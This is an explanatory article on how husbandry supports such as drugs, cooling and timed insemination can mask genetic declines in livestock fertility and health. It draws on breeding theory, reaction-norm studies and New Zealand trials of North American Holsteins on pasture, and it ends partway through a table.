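# How Husbandry Hides the Genetic Costs of Livestock Selection

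## How husbandry can hide a genetic cost

Livestock breeders choose which animals become parents so that the next generation yields more milk, meat or eggs. This has greatly increased production. Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021) report in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* that in less than half a century the growth rate of chickens rose almost fivefold and the yearly output of laying hens doubled, while the milk yield of dairy cows has risen by about 140 kg a year since the 1970s. Health and fertility have often declined. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) drew on more than 100 publications in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* and concluded that broilers (chickens bred for meat), pigs and dairy cows from highly selected populations are at greater risk of metabolic, reproductive and immune problems.

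Many of these animals still perform well because farmers supply what the animals lack. A support is anything husbandry supplies, such as a drug, a cooling fan, a measured ration or a caesarean, that lets an animal perform despite a weakness. Masking occurs when a support keeps observed performance up while the genetic capacity to perform without it declines. A milk record alone cannot show whether the cow's own constitution or the farmer's extra effort is keeping her yield up.

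### Selection and its side effects

An animal's measurable traits depend on its genes and on everything that has happened to it since conception. Breeders care about its breeding value, the part of its merit that it passes on. They cannot observe this directly, so they estimate it from the records of the animal and its relatives. They expect a calf's breeding value to be midway between those of its parents. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from differences in breeding value. Rauw and colleagues give about 40% for growth in meat poultry and 20 to 35% for milk yield. Fertility is less heritable because the environment accounts for most of its variation.

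That difference shaped which traits breeders selected for. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, point out that breeding programmes favoured traits such as growth that were easy to record and responded quickly to selection, and neglected health and welfare traits that were hard or costly to record.

Selecting for one trait also moves others. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genes affect two traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. It arises when a single gene acts on both traits, or when neighbouring genes travel together on a chromosome. The textbook formula, which Rauw and colleagues set out, gives the change per generation in a trait that nobody is selecting for:

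change in trait 2 = i × h₁ × h₂ × r_G × σ₂

The term i is the intensity of selection on trait 1 (how far above average the chosen parents are, in standard deviations), h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_G is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. As an invented example, suppose the heritability is 0.30 for milk yield and 0.05 for fertility, the genetic correlation between them is −0.4, and the intensity is 1. Fertility then falls by about a twentieth of a standard deviation each generation. No farmer would notice such a small drop, and slightly better feeding would cancel it. After ten generations the loss is half a standard deviation. A correlation of −0.4 is plausible. In the studies that Rauw and colleagues tabulate, the genetic correlation between milk yield and the time from calving to the next conception ranged from 0.15 to 0.68,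 meaning that higher yield went with a longer wait.

Farm records can conceal the link altogether. The correlation a farmer sees between two traits, r_P, has a genetic and an environmental part:

r_P = h₁h₂r_G + e₁e₂r_E

Each e is the square root of one minus the heritability, and r_E is the correlation between the environmental influences on the two traits. Cows on a well-run farm may both milk well and conceive well, which makes r_E positive. With the invented figures above, an r_E of only 0.06 brings the observed correlation to zero, so a simple comparison of good and bad cows would not reveal a sizeable genetic conflict.

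The same confusion arises in comparisons between years. A population's genetic trend is the change in its average breeding value over time, separate from changes in management. Yearly averages of milk, growth, disease and fertility mix genetic and management changes.

### What farmers supply

The main supports cover rather different weaknesses:

| Support | Weakness it can cover |
|---|---|
| Antibiotics, zinc oxide and other drugs | Poor resistance to infection, above all in young animals |
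| Strict hygiene and barriers against disease | A weak immune response |
| Cooling and climate control | Trouble shedding the heat that high output generates |
| Rationed feed | An appetite that drives parent birds of broiler lines to harmful weights |
| Energy-dense feed | An intake too small for the animal's output |
| Caesarean birth | Calves too large or muscular for a natural birth |
| Artificial insemination | Males too heavy to mate |
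| Hormone treatment and insemination at a fixed time | Faint signs of heat, the cow's fertile period |
| Close individual care | Illness or injury that the animal would not overcome alone |

None of these proves a genetic problem, since farmers also cool and vaccinate healthy animals. In turkeys, though, the connection is clear. Rauw and colleagues recount that selection for muscle produced males so heavy that they injured the hens' backs during natural mating. Breeders switched to artificial insemination for every hen, which added a routine labour cost but let them keep selecting for weight when the mating problem would otherwise have halted the programme.

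### Two routes to masking

Husbandry can make up for a genetic weakness in the living animal. One dairy experiment in Rauw and colleagues' review compared ten cows from a line selected for milk for 20 years with ten cows of average merit. Both groups first ovulated about a month after calving, but the selected cows first showed heat at 66 days, against 43 days for the others. A farmer who watches for heat will miss many fertile days in such cows. Hormone treatment solves this by fixing the time of ovulation, so the farmer doesn't need to detect heat. Fricke and Lauber (2023) report that, with sex-sorted semen, Jersey cows on a hormonal fertility programme were more fertile than cows inseminated after farmers detected heat. The treatment improves the herd's fertility figures without changing the cows' genes.

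Husbandry support can also remove selection against fragile animals. In a flock without drugs, chicks with poor immunity tend to die or leave few offspring, so the genes responsible become rarer. Antibiotics keep such chicks alive, and some of them become parents. Douhard and colleagues suggest that in intensive poultry farming, heavy antibiotic use and low exposure to disease could let genetic variants that suppress immunity persist and accumulate. They offer this as a possible explanation of the conflict between growth and immunity, but they do not measure it. Rauw and Gomez-Raya (2015), in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, trace the underlying principle in evolutionary biology to a work of 1938: natural selection acts only on the responses that an environment triggers, so an animal's capacity to respond to anything else can drift.

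Husbandry can make breeders' own selection less accurate in the same way. Timed insemination "masks cows' fertility performance", according to *Effect of synchronized breeding on genetic evaluations of fertility traits* (2021), so that genetically inferior and superior cows produce similar records. *Potential effects of hormonal synchronized breeding on genetic evaluations of fertility traits* (Oliveira Junior, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) notes that about 30% of Canadian dairy producers use the method. In that paper's simulation, the correlation between the estimated ranking of bulls and the true one dropped from 0.67 to 0.38 as the number of treated cows rose. A breeder using such records to improve fertility would often pick the wrong bulls. Adding genetically correlated traits to the calculation removed the bias, at least in the simulation.

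The distinction matters when a support is withdrawn. If the support has only compensated for genetic weakness, performance drops to what the genes allow and stays there. If it has also shielded fragile animals from selection, the drop is larger the more generations the support has lasted, and reversing it is slow. Rauw and colleagues estimate that a change of breeding programme takes five to ten years to produce a real change in commercial herds and flocks.

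### Resource allocation theory

Animal scientists usually use resource allocation theory to explain why higher output would weaken an animal. The theory starts from the fact that energy or nutrients used in one process cannot be used in another. Two traits that draw on the same supply can both rise when the supply grows. When the supply is short, more of one means less of the other, and a negative genetic correlation appears between them.

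Beilharz and colleagues (1993), building on work by Goddard and Beilharz from 1977, put the argument in a simple mathematical form, which Rauw and colleagues adopt. The resources used by an animal's functions add up, while the components of its fitness multiply. In an invented example, a sow has ten units of energy to divide between number of litters and litter size, and each unit gives either one litter or one piglet per litter. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 piglets. Eight units on litter size and two on number of litters give 8 × 2 = 16. Natural selection therefore favours intermediate values of both, but a breeder who ranks sows by litter size alone will prefer the sow with litters of eight.

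The same logic applies if the trait is immunity, or the reserves an animal needs to get through a hot week, instead of the number of litters. Rauw and colleagues expect the traits that breeders leave out of their goal to lose resources first, leaving the animal with no buffer against unexpected stress. Better husbandry gives the animal more resources. With sixteen units, the sow can bear litters of eight and still have eight units for everything else, which hides the trade-off. Rauw and colleagues note that richer feed or disease-free housing may prevent the side effects, but the population may become more dependent on that environment.

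Van der Waaij turned the theory into a computer simulation in *A resource allocation model describing consequences of artificial selection under metabolic stress* (2004). Each simulated animal had a genetic potential for production, a potential for taking in resources, and a rule for dividing them between production and fitness (maintenance, health and reproduction). When the share for fitness fell below a threshold that depended on the environment, the animal reproduced less and was less likely to survive. The simulation selected for observed production alone over 40 generations. Once intake became limiting, reproduction declined and the animals grew more sensitive to their environment, to a degree that depended on the heritabilities and the environment.

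The correlations between production and its underlying traits also changed nonlinearly from one generation to the next. A breeder could therefore look for a cost early on, find none, and wrongly conclude that none would appear later. Dairy data loosely fit that pattern. A review that Rauw and colleagues cite found little association between milk yield and poor fertility in data from before 1970, but more often found a conflict in data from after 1975, as yields rose. Limited intake was enough to produce such a result in the simulation, but because the simulation assumed a penalty for neglecting fitness, it cannot establish that the same process occurred in real herds.

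An animal that produces more needs more resources, yet Rauw and Gomez-Raya observe that breeding programmes have often selected for higher production while also selecting for better feed efficiency and less body fat. Their example is young sows. Selection for lean growth reduced how much these sows choose to eat and how much fat they carry, while selection for prolificacy gave them larger, faster-growing litters to feed. They therefore need more resources for lactation but have less feed intake and body fat to supply them.

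### Efficient pigs that cope well

If the theory held in this simple form, animals bred to eat less for the same output should be the most fragile. Scientists have tested this with residual feed intake, the difference between what an animal eats and what it would be expected to eat given its size and growth. An efficient pig has a low value, meaning that it grows about as fast as other pigs on less feed. *Divergent selection for residual feed intake in the growing pig* (Gilbert, Billon and colleagues, 2017) reviews nine generations of selection in France that produced one efficient and one inefficient line of Large White pigs. The review includes tests under heat, inflammation and lactation.

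One experiment housed growing pigs from two such lines in clean or dirty pens for six weeks. Both lines had more pneumonia and lung damage in dirty pens, but the health of the efficient line suffered less, according to *Tissue-specific responses of antioxidant pathways to poor hygiene conditions in growing pigs*. The growth results are less clear. *Selection for feed efficiency elicits different postprandial plasma metabolite profiles* describes growth as more affected in the inefficient pigs, but *Poor hygiene of housing conditions influences energy metabolism*, which covers a subset of 32 animals, reports that dirty pens slowed growth in both lines with no detectable difference between them. Slides from Iowa State University report a similar test in which infection with porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome virus cut daily growth less in efficient pigs than in inefficient ones.

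Hermesch, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Selection for productivity and robustness traits in pigs*, reviewed how more and less efficient pig lines responded to various challenges. The efficient line's responses were often similar or better, which they called "somewhat unexpected results". However, *Acute systemic inflammatory response to lipopolysaccharide stimulation in pigs* acknowledges that work on chickens and beef cattle did find weaker immunity after selection for efficiency.

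Douhard and colleagues tested the theory more widely. They gathered comparisons between fast-growing and slower-growing lines or breeds to see whether the productive animals used less energy to maintain their bodies. They found no difference in 10 of 21 cases. Poultry mostly fitted the theory, but in all four pig studies the productive animals used more energy for maintenance. Selection for feed efficiency did not consistently reduce health or fertility either, and in two pig experiments the efficient mothers had larger litters. One reason may be that productive animals eat more. Milk yield per cow in the United States doubled between 1970 and 2014, while feed intake rose by 70%.

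Most of these measurements come from early adulthood, and farmers commonly slaughter dairy cattle, pigs, sheep and goats before 30% of their possible lifespan. The evidence is therefore thin for later life, when a hidden cost would be most likely to appear. Still, the pig results show that high output or high efficiency is not in itself a sign of concealed weakness. A claim that husbandry is masking a genetic cost needs direct evidence for the particular breed and type of support.

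### What a claim of masking must show

In a hypothetical dairy herd, 45% of inseminations lead to a pregnancy in year 0. Over the next 20 years, genetic decline lowers that rate by 0.5 percentage points a year, and better management raises it by the same amount. The farmer sees 45% every year and concludes that fertility is stable. If the farmer then withdraws all the management improvements made since year 0, the rate falls to 35%, exposing 20 years of genetic loss at once.

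Now add a neighbouring herd with the same improvements in management and no genetic change at all:

| Conception rate | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 20, added support withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd with genetic decline | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Herd with no genetic change | 45% | 55% | 45% |

Both herds lose 10 points on withdrawal, so the size of the drop cannot tell them apart. What gives the declining herd away is that it lands below its own starting point under the old conditions. (The sums also assume that management helps every cow equally. If fragile cows gain more from it than sound ones, withdrawal will cost them more.)

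To show that husbandry masks a genetic weakness, researchers must first show that the weakness appears when the support is absent or inadequate. The obvious test is to withdraw the support, but an accident can also reveal the weakness. For example, when the bacterial disease erysipelas broke out in an experimental turkey flock, 11.8% of the birds from a line selected for body weight died.

It also has to show that the weakness is genetic. Animals may fail because the farmer withdrew a support abruptly or because the barn was already dirty. To rule out these causes, researchers can keep animals of different breeding under the same conditions. The turkey flock included birds from an unselected control line, and only 1.6% of those died, so bad housing cannot explain the higher death rate among the selected birds.

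Finally, the weakness must have grown under selection, because selection can't be blamed for a breed that was always delicate. Showing this requires a comparison across time, which is the hardest evidence to get. Rauw and colleagues cite a trial that raised commercial broilers of 1991 beside birds from a line kept without selection since 1957. By 42 days, 9.7% of the modern birds had died, against 2.2% of the older type. But the two lines came from different populations, so part of the difference may predate the selection. Frozen semen allows a closer match. Silalahi, Tribout and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the effects of selection on sow efficiency and robustness*, mated Large White sows to 17 boars from 1977 and 23 boars from 1998, so that descendants of both generations could live on the same farms with the same feed and care.

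## Testing whether the best genotype changes with the environment

Semen from earlier decades is scarce, but relatives living under different conditions are easy to find. Artificial insemination can give one dairy bull daughters on hundreds of farms, some with cooled barns and rich feed and some without. If husbandry helps one bull's daughters more than another's, the gap between the two families will change from farm to farm. Geneticists call it genotype-by-environment interaction when the differences between genotypes change with the environment. In its strong form, re-ranking, the best genotype in one environment is not the best in another.

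Animal breeders usually can't test copies of a single genotype in several places, as plant breeders can, so they spread the offspring of each sire (father) over the environments and compare the family averages. *Genomic analysis of the slope of the reaction norm for body weight* (Waters, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian research flock bred this way from 2007 to 2011. Each year, its managers inseminated ewes at eight sites across southern Australia with semen from about 100 rams, many of which they used at several sites. As long as each ram's mates are a fair sample of the ewes at a site, the family averages there differ mainly because of the rams' genes.

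### Treating one trait as two

Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, proposed treating performance in two environments, such as growth on rich feed and growth on poor feed, as two traits with a genetic correlation between them. If the correlation is 1, families rank in the same order on both feeds, but if it is 0, a family's growth on rich feed does not help predict its growth on poor feed.

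The correlation also determines how much improvement carries over. Suppose a breeder selects in environment A but wants better animals for environment B. Compared with selecting in B directly, the gain in B is:

indirect gain / direct gain = r_G × (i_A × h_A) / (i_B × h_B)

As before, i is the intensity of selection and h is the square root of the heritability in each environment. If these are equal in A and B, the ratio is r_G. If r_G is 0.5, a breeder who could add 10 g to daily growth on ordinary farms by selecting there would add only 5 g by selecting on a better farm.

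Selecting in the other environment can still give a larger response if heritability is much higher there, which Falconer considered the only justification for doing so. With a correlation of 0.5, h (the square root of heritability) must double to make up the loss, so heritability must be four times as high, say 0.40 instead of 0.10. With a correlation of 0.8, a heritability of 0.40 instead of 0.25 is just enough.

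Breeders use two rough thresholds for the genetic correlation between environments. Below about 0.8, they try to record relatives in both environments. This threshold is a convention, usually credited to the geneticist Alan Robertson, and corresponds to losing a fifth of the gain when the other terms are equal. *Genomic Selection Improves Response to Selection in Resilience* (Mulder, 2016) states that the environments need separate breeding programmes below 0.6 to 0.7, a range taken from Mulder's earlier work with colleagues.

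A simplified calculation shows roughly why the second threshold lies there. It assumes that both environments matter equally and that breeders know every breeding value exactly. If they select a single population on its average merit in the two environments, the gain in each environment is √((1 + r_G)/2) of what a population of the same size could achieve if selected for that environment alone. At a correlation of 0.65, this is 91%. Two separate programmes avoid this loss, but each has only half the candidates. A breeder who used to keep the best 1% must now keep the best 2% to have enough parents, which lowers selection intensity by about 9%, so the two options give about the same gain. If the breeder starts by keeping 5% instead, the gains are equal at a correlation of about 0.45, so the threshold is only a guide.

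Mulder reports that most genetic correlations between environments in livestock exceed 0.8, though they are lower between extreme environments. One of the more important contrasts is between the protected farm where a company selects its pigs and the ordinary farms that raise their descendants.

### Drawing a line for each sire

Farms rarely fall into two neat groups. They vary gradually in feed, temperature and disease, and a reaction norm describes how one genotype's performance changes along such a scale. The simplest version is a straight line:

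performance = level + slope × E

E is the quality of the environment, with 0 for the average farm and negative values for worse ones. The level is a sire's merit on the average farm, and the slope is the amount that merit changes for each unit of E. Here are three invented sires:

| Sire | Poor farm (E = −1) | Average farm (E = 0) | Good farm (E = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 + 10E | 90 | 100 | 110 |
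| B: 98 + 4E | 94 | 98 | 102 |
| C: 90 + 9E | 81 | 90 | 99 |

Sires A and B change rank depending on the environment. Setting 100 + 10E equal to 98 + 4E gives E = −1/3, so their lines cross on farms slightly below average. A breeder who tests both on good farms will choose A, but farmers with poor conditions would do better with B.

A and C differ only in scale. C always reaches 90% of A's performance, so the gap widens from 9 units on the poor farm to 11 on the good one, but a breeder would choose A everywhere. If all sires differed in this way, the genetic correlation between environments would be 1, even though the gaps between sires were wider on the good farm. Scale still matters when judging dependence on support. Although A ranks first on both farms, it loses 20 units between the good farm and the poor one, while C loses 18.

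Changes in the order of lines connect the two methods. *Selection in different environments* (Falconer, 1990) examines data on ten inbred lines of a tobacco species, *Nicotiana rustica*, grown under eight combinations of sowing date and planting density. Between the two most extreme environments, only 7 of the 45 pairs of lines changed order and the genetic correlation was 0.93, so even a correlation that high allows some reversals.

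For straight reaction norms, one can also calculate the genetic correlation between any two environments. If level and slope are genetically independent, with variances V_L and V_S, the correlation between environments E₁ and E₂ is:

r_G = (V_L + E₁E₂V_S) / √((V_L + E₁²V_S)(V_L + E₂²V_S))

Mulder's calculations used a level variance of 0.30 and a slope variance of 0.05, and measured the environment in standard deviations. With these values, the correlation between the average environment and one that is one standard deviation better is 0.93. The correlation falls to 0.71 when the two environments are one standard deviation below and above the average, and to 0.20 when they are two standard deviations below and above it. The animals' genes are the same in all three comparisons, so researchers who compare only similar farms can find almost no re-ranking in a population that would re-rank heavily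 under harsher conditions.

To separate re-ranking from scale, Waters and colleagues subtract from each animal's slope the part that its level predicts:

corrected slope = slope − (covariance of level and slope / variance of level) × level

Waters and colleagues found both scale effects and re-ranking in 22,513 Australian lambs. In one version of the model, genetic variance in body weight rose by 177% from poor to good growing conditions. The genetic correlation between body weight in poor and good conditions was 0.44 to 0.49, well below the threshold for separate breeding programmes. But the balance between scale and re-ranking depended on a statistical choice. The genetic correlation between level and slope was 0.52 when they assumed that non-genetic variation was the same in every environment, but 0.18 when they let it change with the environment, which fitted the data better.

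### Whether to select under good or bad conditions

If genotypes respond differently to conditions, breeders have to decide which conditions to select animals in. The British animal scientist John Hammond argued in 1947 for good conditions, in which animals can show their merit. He had already made this case for beef cattle in *The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock* (1935). The valuable loin develops late and needs ample feed, so on poor pasture a breeder can't tell a genetically poor animal from a good one that is underfed. Hammond added that the best beef breeds came from areas of good nutrition, and that herds on poor range deteriorated as meat animals unless they kept receiving breeding stock from such areas. In terms of Falconer's ratio, Hammond was in effect claiming that good conditions raise heritability, and assuming that the genetic correlation is high enough for the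 gain to carry over to poorer conditions.

Falconer (1960) tested this in mice in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*. In the larger of two experiments, he selected one line for fast growth on normal feed and another for fast growth on feed diluted with 50% ground oat husks, which slowed growth by about a fifth. Each line had twelve breeding pairs per generation. Their first litters ate the diet used to select their line and their second litters ate the other diet, so he could measure growth on both diets in every generation.

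After 13 generations, the mice selected on normal feed grew about 40% more than their ancestors on that feed, but no better than their ancestors on diluted feed. The mice selected on diluted feed grew about 30% more than their ancestors on it, and as fast as the other line on normal feed. They were also leaner and, judging by the weight of their pups at weaning, better mothers. Over the first seven generations of selection for faster growth, the heritability Falconer calculated from the response was 0.26 on normal feed and 0.31 on diluted feed, so good conditions did not make genetic merit easier to see, as Hammond had argued they would. Falconer concluded that breeders should select in the worst conditions under which their animals will have to perform. *Selection of performance-tested young bulls and indirect responses* draws on this work in recommending pasture over the feedlot for testing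 bulls of the Nellore beef breed.

In *Nutritional influences on the outcome of selection*, Falconer (1977) no longer trusted the one-sided result. It made no genetic sense, because one line implied a correlation near 0 between growth on the two diets and the other implied a correlation near 1. The first four generations had given a consistent estimate of about 0.66. Falconer now thought chance was the most likely explanation, since random changes in gene frequency can be large when each line has so few parents and no replicate. The poor diet had also changed. Falconer had stored a single batch for the first ten generations, and by generation 7 even unselected mice grew 10% less on it than at the start. This would have hidden some of the improvement in the line selected on normal feed, but it can't explain why the other line did better on the same diet.

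A small feeding trial compared four males from each line on diluted feed. Males from the line selected on that feed gained 11.1 g in three weeks, while males from the other line gained 1.7 g. They also wasted less food, and Falconer thought they had become better at picking the edible part out of the husks. Such an advantage is specific to a diet full of husks and gives no reason to expect that the mice would have coped better with heat or infection.

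In 1990 Falconer reviewed experiments on a fungus, mice, pigs and flour beetles, comparing upward selection in the better and the poorer of two environments. Selection in the poorer environment raised average performance across both by more in 8 of 13 cases. Falconer could find no theoretical reason to expect this, and withdrew the general prediction that selection in the poorer environment would raise average performance more.

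The effect on sensitivity was far more consistent. Falconer measured sensitivity as the difference between a line's performance in the two environments, relative to the same difference in unselected stock. Selection for higher performance in the better environment raised sensitivity in 12 of the 13 cases, and in every case it left the animals or fungi more sensitive than selection in the poorer environment did. In the pig experiment, six generations of selection for growth on full feed raised sensitivity to feed by about 30%, compared with 10% in pigs selected on restricted feed. Falconer read some of the values off graphs, so the individual figures are approximate. Still, the experiments support a central part of the case about masking, that breeding for output in good conditions tends to produce animals that rely more on those conditions.

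### Little re-ranking among dairy bulls

Dairy cattle are well suited to reaction-norm studies because each bull can have many daughters in many recorded herds. The studies that Rauw and Gomez-Raya reviewed mostly found that bulls' daughters differed in sensitivity to the environment, but not enough to change which bulls were best on ordinary farms. In a Dutch study, 12 of 14 measures of the herd environment gave significant reaction norms for milk traits, yet the ranking of bulls hardly changed. A Nordic study of protein yield and fertility found significant variation in slope but little re-ranking except between extreme environments. Results were similar for Guernsey cattle in four countries. Danish, German and Australian studies of Holsteins found small interactions between genotype and environment, or none that mattered economically.

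There were exceptions. In New Zealand, Holstein Friesians of overseas origin ranked better in high-producing herds, and Jerseys ranked better in low-producing herds on grass. Re-ranking was also more common in Brazilian beef cattle. Among Devon cattle there, most re-ranking occurred in the most restrictive environments, and Angus bulls imported from North America were more sensitive to the environment than local ones. This pattern fits the calculation with Mulder's figures. Commercial dairy herds that all feed and house their cows fairly well cover only a short part of the scale, so the lines are less likely to cross within it.

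A dairy farmer can rely on these results more when choosing which bull to buy than when predicting the effect of withdrawing a support that nearly every herd in the data received.

### Whether the slopes predict anything

A computer can fit a slope to any set of records, so estimated slopes need checking against animals that did not contribute to them. In *Validation of reaction norm breeding values for robustness in Australian sheep*, Waters, Clark and colleagues (2024) checked slopes for body weight after weaning. They measured the environment by the average growth rate of lambs raised together, adjusted for factors such as age, sex and parentage. They divided the offspring of 337 rams into three parts, estimated each ram's slope from two parts and compared it with how the remaining offspring performed across environments.

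The average correlation between predicted and actual slopes was 0.21, compared with 0.67 for the rams' general level. A stricter test used lambs born from 2007 to 2010 to make predictions for the 2011 offspring of 88 rams, and the correlation for slope was 0.28. These predictions are weak, but slopes are hard to measure even when the genetics are known, and a simulation with the same number of rams gave an expected correlation of only 0.12.

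The team also compared the research flock with records from commercial Merino breeders. For 253 rams with offspring in both, the two sets of slope estimates had a correlation of 0.22. For the 65 rams with the most offspring, the correlation was 0.33, close to the maximum of 0.37 expected given the accuracy of the estimates. Waters and colleagues conclude that slopes are real enough to select on, provided that breeders use rams across a wide range of environments. The estimate for a single ram with a few dozen offspring is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

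### How the comparison can mislead

The same fish can appear to re-rank moderately or severely between farms, depending on how researchers describe the environment. *Identifying environmental variables explaining genotype-by-environment interaction for body weight of rainbow trout* estimated genetic correlations between fish farms using several descriptors. The lowest correlation was about 0.6 using water temperature, but 0.35 using day-degrees, a measure that combines time and temperature.

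Many livestock studies avoid the choice by using the herd's average production. This combines the effects of feed, weather and disease in one number, but it also includes the effects of the animals' genes, since some herds produce more because their owners bought better bulls. Rauw and Gomez-Raya cite simulations in which including these genetic effects made environments look more variable than they were and differences in slope look smaller. Herd averages also make masking harder to detect. A hot farm with fans and a cool farm without them may have the same average, so the analysis treats them as the same environment and can't show whether a bull's daughters need the fans. To test a particular support, researchers have to record which animals receive it or measure the stress directly, as they do when they fit slopes against temperature and humidity.

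Small data sets can show re-ranking that isn't real. Rauw and Gomez-Raya describe a study of litter size in two commercial pig lines and their cross, with daughters spread over the Americas, Europe, Asia and Australia. As the researchers added records, the genetic share of the differences in sensitivity shrank and re-ranking became less frequent. Conclusions about the worst and best environments are the least reliable, because few animals live there and the estimates depend largely on a straight line fitted to the many animals in average environments. For this reason, Waters and colleagues restricted their 2022 comparison to environments within 1.5 standard deviations of the average.

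A high genetic correlation can also mislead, because it measures whether families keep their order, and they may do so even if all of them perform much worse in one environment. If every family in a breed needed a drug to the same degree, the correlation between farms with and without the drug would be 1, even though the whole breed depended on it. Researchers therefore need to look at the average drop in performance as well as the correlation.

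### From re-ranking to a loss of robustness

Even if a well-designed study finds that sires A and B change rank between environments, sires fifty years ago may have done so too. To show a loss of robustness, researchers need to find a genetic trend in the slope of performance against environment. They can average the estimated slopes of animals born in each year, or raise old and new lines side by side in several environments. The French comparison of sows descended from boars of 1977 and 1998 could be used this way if researchers kept each group in both good and poor conditions.

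There is some reason to expect slopes to steepen. Rauw and Gomez-Raya cite a genetic marker study in which the genetic correlation between production and sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 0.88, so most genes that raised one also raised the other. In a simulation they describe, selection for high output in a steadily improving environment increased sensitivity. They expect the change to be slow because slopes have low heritability.

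A steeper slope is still not the same as masking. In an invented population, the average animal of 1980 performs at 80 + 4E. Two possible descendants in 2020 have the same steeper slope but different levels:

| Average animal | Poor farm (E = −1) | Good farm (E = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980: 80 + 4E | 76 | 84 |
| 2020, large rise in level: 100 + 10E | 90 | 110 |
| 2020, small rise in level: 84 + 10E | 74 | 94 |

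Both modern populations are more sensitive to the environment than their ancestors. The population with the large rise in level outperforms its ancestors even on poor farms, so good husbandry isn't hiding any loss in this trait. The population with the small rise performs 10 units better than its ancestors on good farms but 2 units worse on poor ones, and a farmer who always provides good conditions would see only the gain. Falconer's mice selected on normal feed were between these two cases, since their performance improved on normal feed and did not change on diluted feed.

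The choice of trait matters as much as the slope of its reaction norm. A cow that still gives more milk than her ancestors on a poor farm may conceive later or fall ill more often as a result, and a reaction norm for milk alone would not show this. Researchers who suspect masking also need reaction norms for fertility, health and survival, with enough animals in poor conditions to estimate the current level of each trait there.

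## North American Holsteins on pasture

Nearly every herd is well fed, so it is hard to learn how cows would breed under poor conditions. New Zealand is an exception because its farmers bought semen from North American Holsteins, which breeders had selected in barns on rich rations, and kept the daughters on pasture.

### A calf every 365 days

Burke and Verkerk, in *The development of reproductive management practices in New Zealand*, report that more than 95% of New Zealand's milk comes from strictly seasonal herds and pasture supplies about 90% of the feed on most farms. The main grass is ryegrass, which grows fast in spring, moderately in summer and little in winter. Farmers therefore want the whole herd to calve in early spring, so that the cows eat most when the grass grows fastest.

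To keep her place in that calendar, a cow must calve every 365 days. Pregnancy takes about 279 days, which leaves about 86 for her to recover from calving, start ovulating again, come into heat and conceive. Farmers begin mating 12 weeks after the planned start of calving, stop 10 to 14 weeks later, and generally cull cows that can't keep to this schedule. A cow that calves six weeks late has only six weeks to recover before mating starts, so she is likely to be late again. The usual measure of success is the six-week in-calf rate, the percentage of the herd that becomes pregnant in the first six weeks of mating. DairyNZ's *Measuring reproduction performance* explains that six weeks covers two heat cycles, and that differences between herds are clearest around then.

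A typical North American confinement herd has no seasonal deadline for conception. Its cows live indoors, eat a total mixed ration (forage, grain and supplements blended into one feed) and calve all year round, so farmers can breed a cow again three weeks later if she fails to conceive. Year-round calving is itself a form of support, because it makes slow conception much less of a problem.

The two populations have common ancestors. By the early 1970s the main New Zealand dairy cow was a Friesian that farmers had selected locally from American stock imported before 1925. From the 1960s they brought in North American genetics again, hoping for very high yields. Burke and Verkerk cite figures showing that the average share of this newer ancestry in replacement heifers (young females that join the milking herd) rose from 1.7% in 1970 to 40.6% in 2000.

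### Grass against a full ration

Kolver (2003), in *Nutritional limitations to increased production on pasture-based systems*, reports an analysis of 100,000 first-lactation cows on farms from 1987 to 1999. Cows with a high proportion of North American ancestry gave 390 litres more milk and 8 kg more protein than the New Zealand type. But only 47% of them produced a calf by artificial insemination within the season, against 61% of the New Zealand type, and only 33% survived from first to fifth lactation, against 60%. When Canadian and New Zealand researchers farmed daughters of both countries' bulls in both countries, the Canadian daughters survived less well in New Zealand, while in Canada, farmers culled more of the New Zealand daughters.

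Kolver, Napper and colleagues (2000) tested the role of feed directly. They kept 14 New Zealand and 9 overseas heifers on grass alone, and 15 New Zealand and 10 overseas heifers on a total mixed ration. The overseas heifers gave more milk but no more milk solids (fat plus protein), and on grass they couldn't maintain acceptable weight and body condition. Kolver's 2003 paper gives fertility figures from a comparison of the same design:

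| | New Zealand, grass | New Zealand, mixed ration | North American, grass | North American, mixed ration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk solids per cow (kg) | 465 | 602 | 459 | 720 |
| Cows not in calf | 7% | 14% | 62% | 29% |

On the mixed ration, the North American cows gave 118 kg more milk solids than the New Zealand cows, but on grass they gave 6 kg less. Their fertility depended even more on the ration. The share that failed to conceive was twice as high on grass, while the New Zealand cows did no worse there. If the groups were as small as in the trial of 2000, one cow more or less would change these percentages by about 7 to 11 points, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap between 62% and 7% is still too wide for one or two cows to explain.

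The main difficulty on pasture is eating enough. Kolver describes an experiment in which high-producing Holsteins on good spring pasture ate 19 kg of dry matter a day, or about 140 kg of wet grass, and gave 29.6 kg of milk. Those on a mixed ration ate 23.4 kg of dry matter and gave 44.1 kg of milk. In a nutritional model, lower intake accounted for 61% of the milk difference, and the energy cows spent on walking, grazing and getting rid of surplus nitrogen accounted for much of the rest.

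A cow that keeps producing milk when she can't eat enough has to draw on her body reserves. Rossi, MacDonald and colleagues (2004) found that by September, early in the New Zealand season, overseas cows had lost more weight and body condition than cows of two local strains, even though they had produced about as much milk solids as the modern local cows.

### Three strains over three years

The largest New Zealand trial also compared cows from different decades. *A Comparison of Three Strains of Holstein-Friesian Grazed on Pasture* (Macdonald, Verkerk and colleagues, 2008) compared 45 cows with 1970s New Zealand genetics, 60 with 1990s New Zealand genetics and 60 of 1990s North American origin. The researchers chose the two 1990s groups to have similar breeding values for milk traits. The trial ran for three years on eleven small farms, with feed allowances from 4.5 to 7 tonnes per cow a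 year. Pryce describes the farms as holding 15 or 20 cows each.

| | New Zealand, 1970s | New Zealand, 1990s | North American, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week in-calf rate | 69% | 69% | 54% |
| Body condition (1 = thinnest, 10 = fattest) | 5.06 | 4.51 | 4.13 |
| Days in milk per year | 286 | 286 | 252 |

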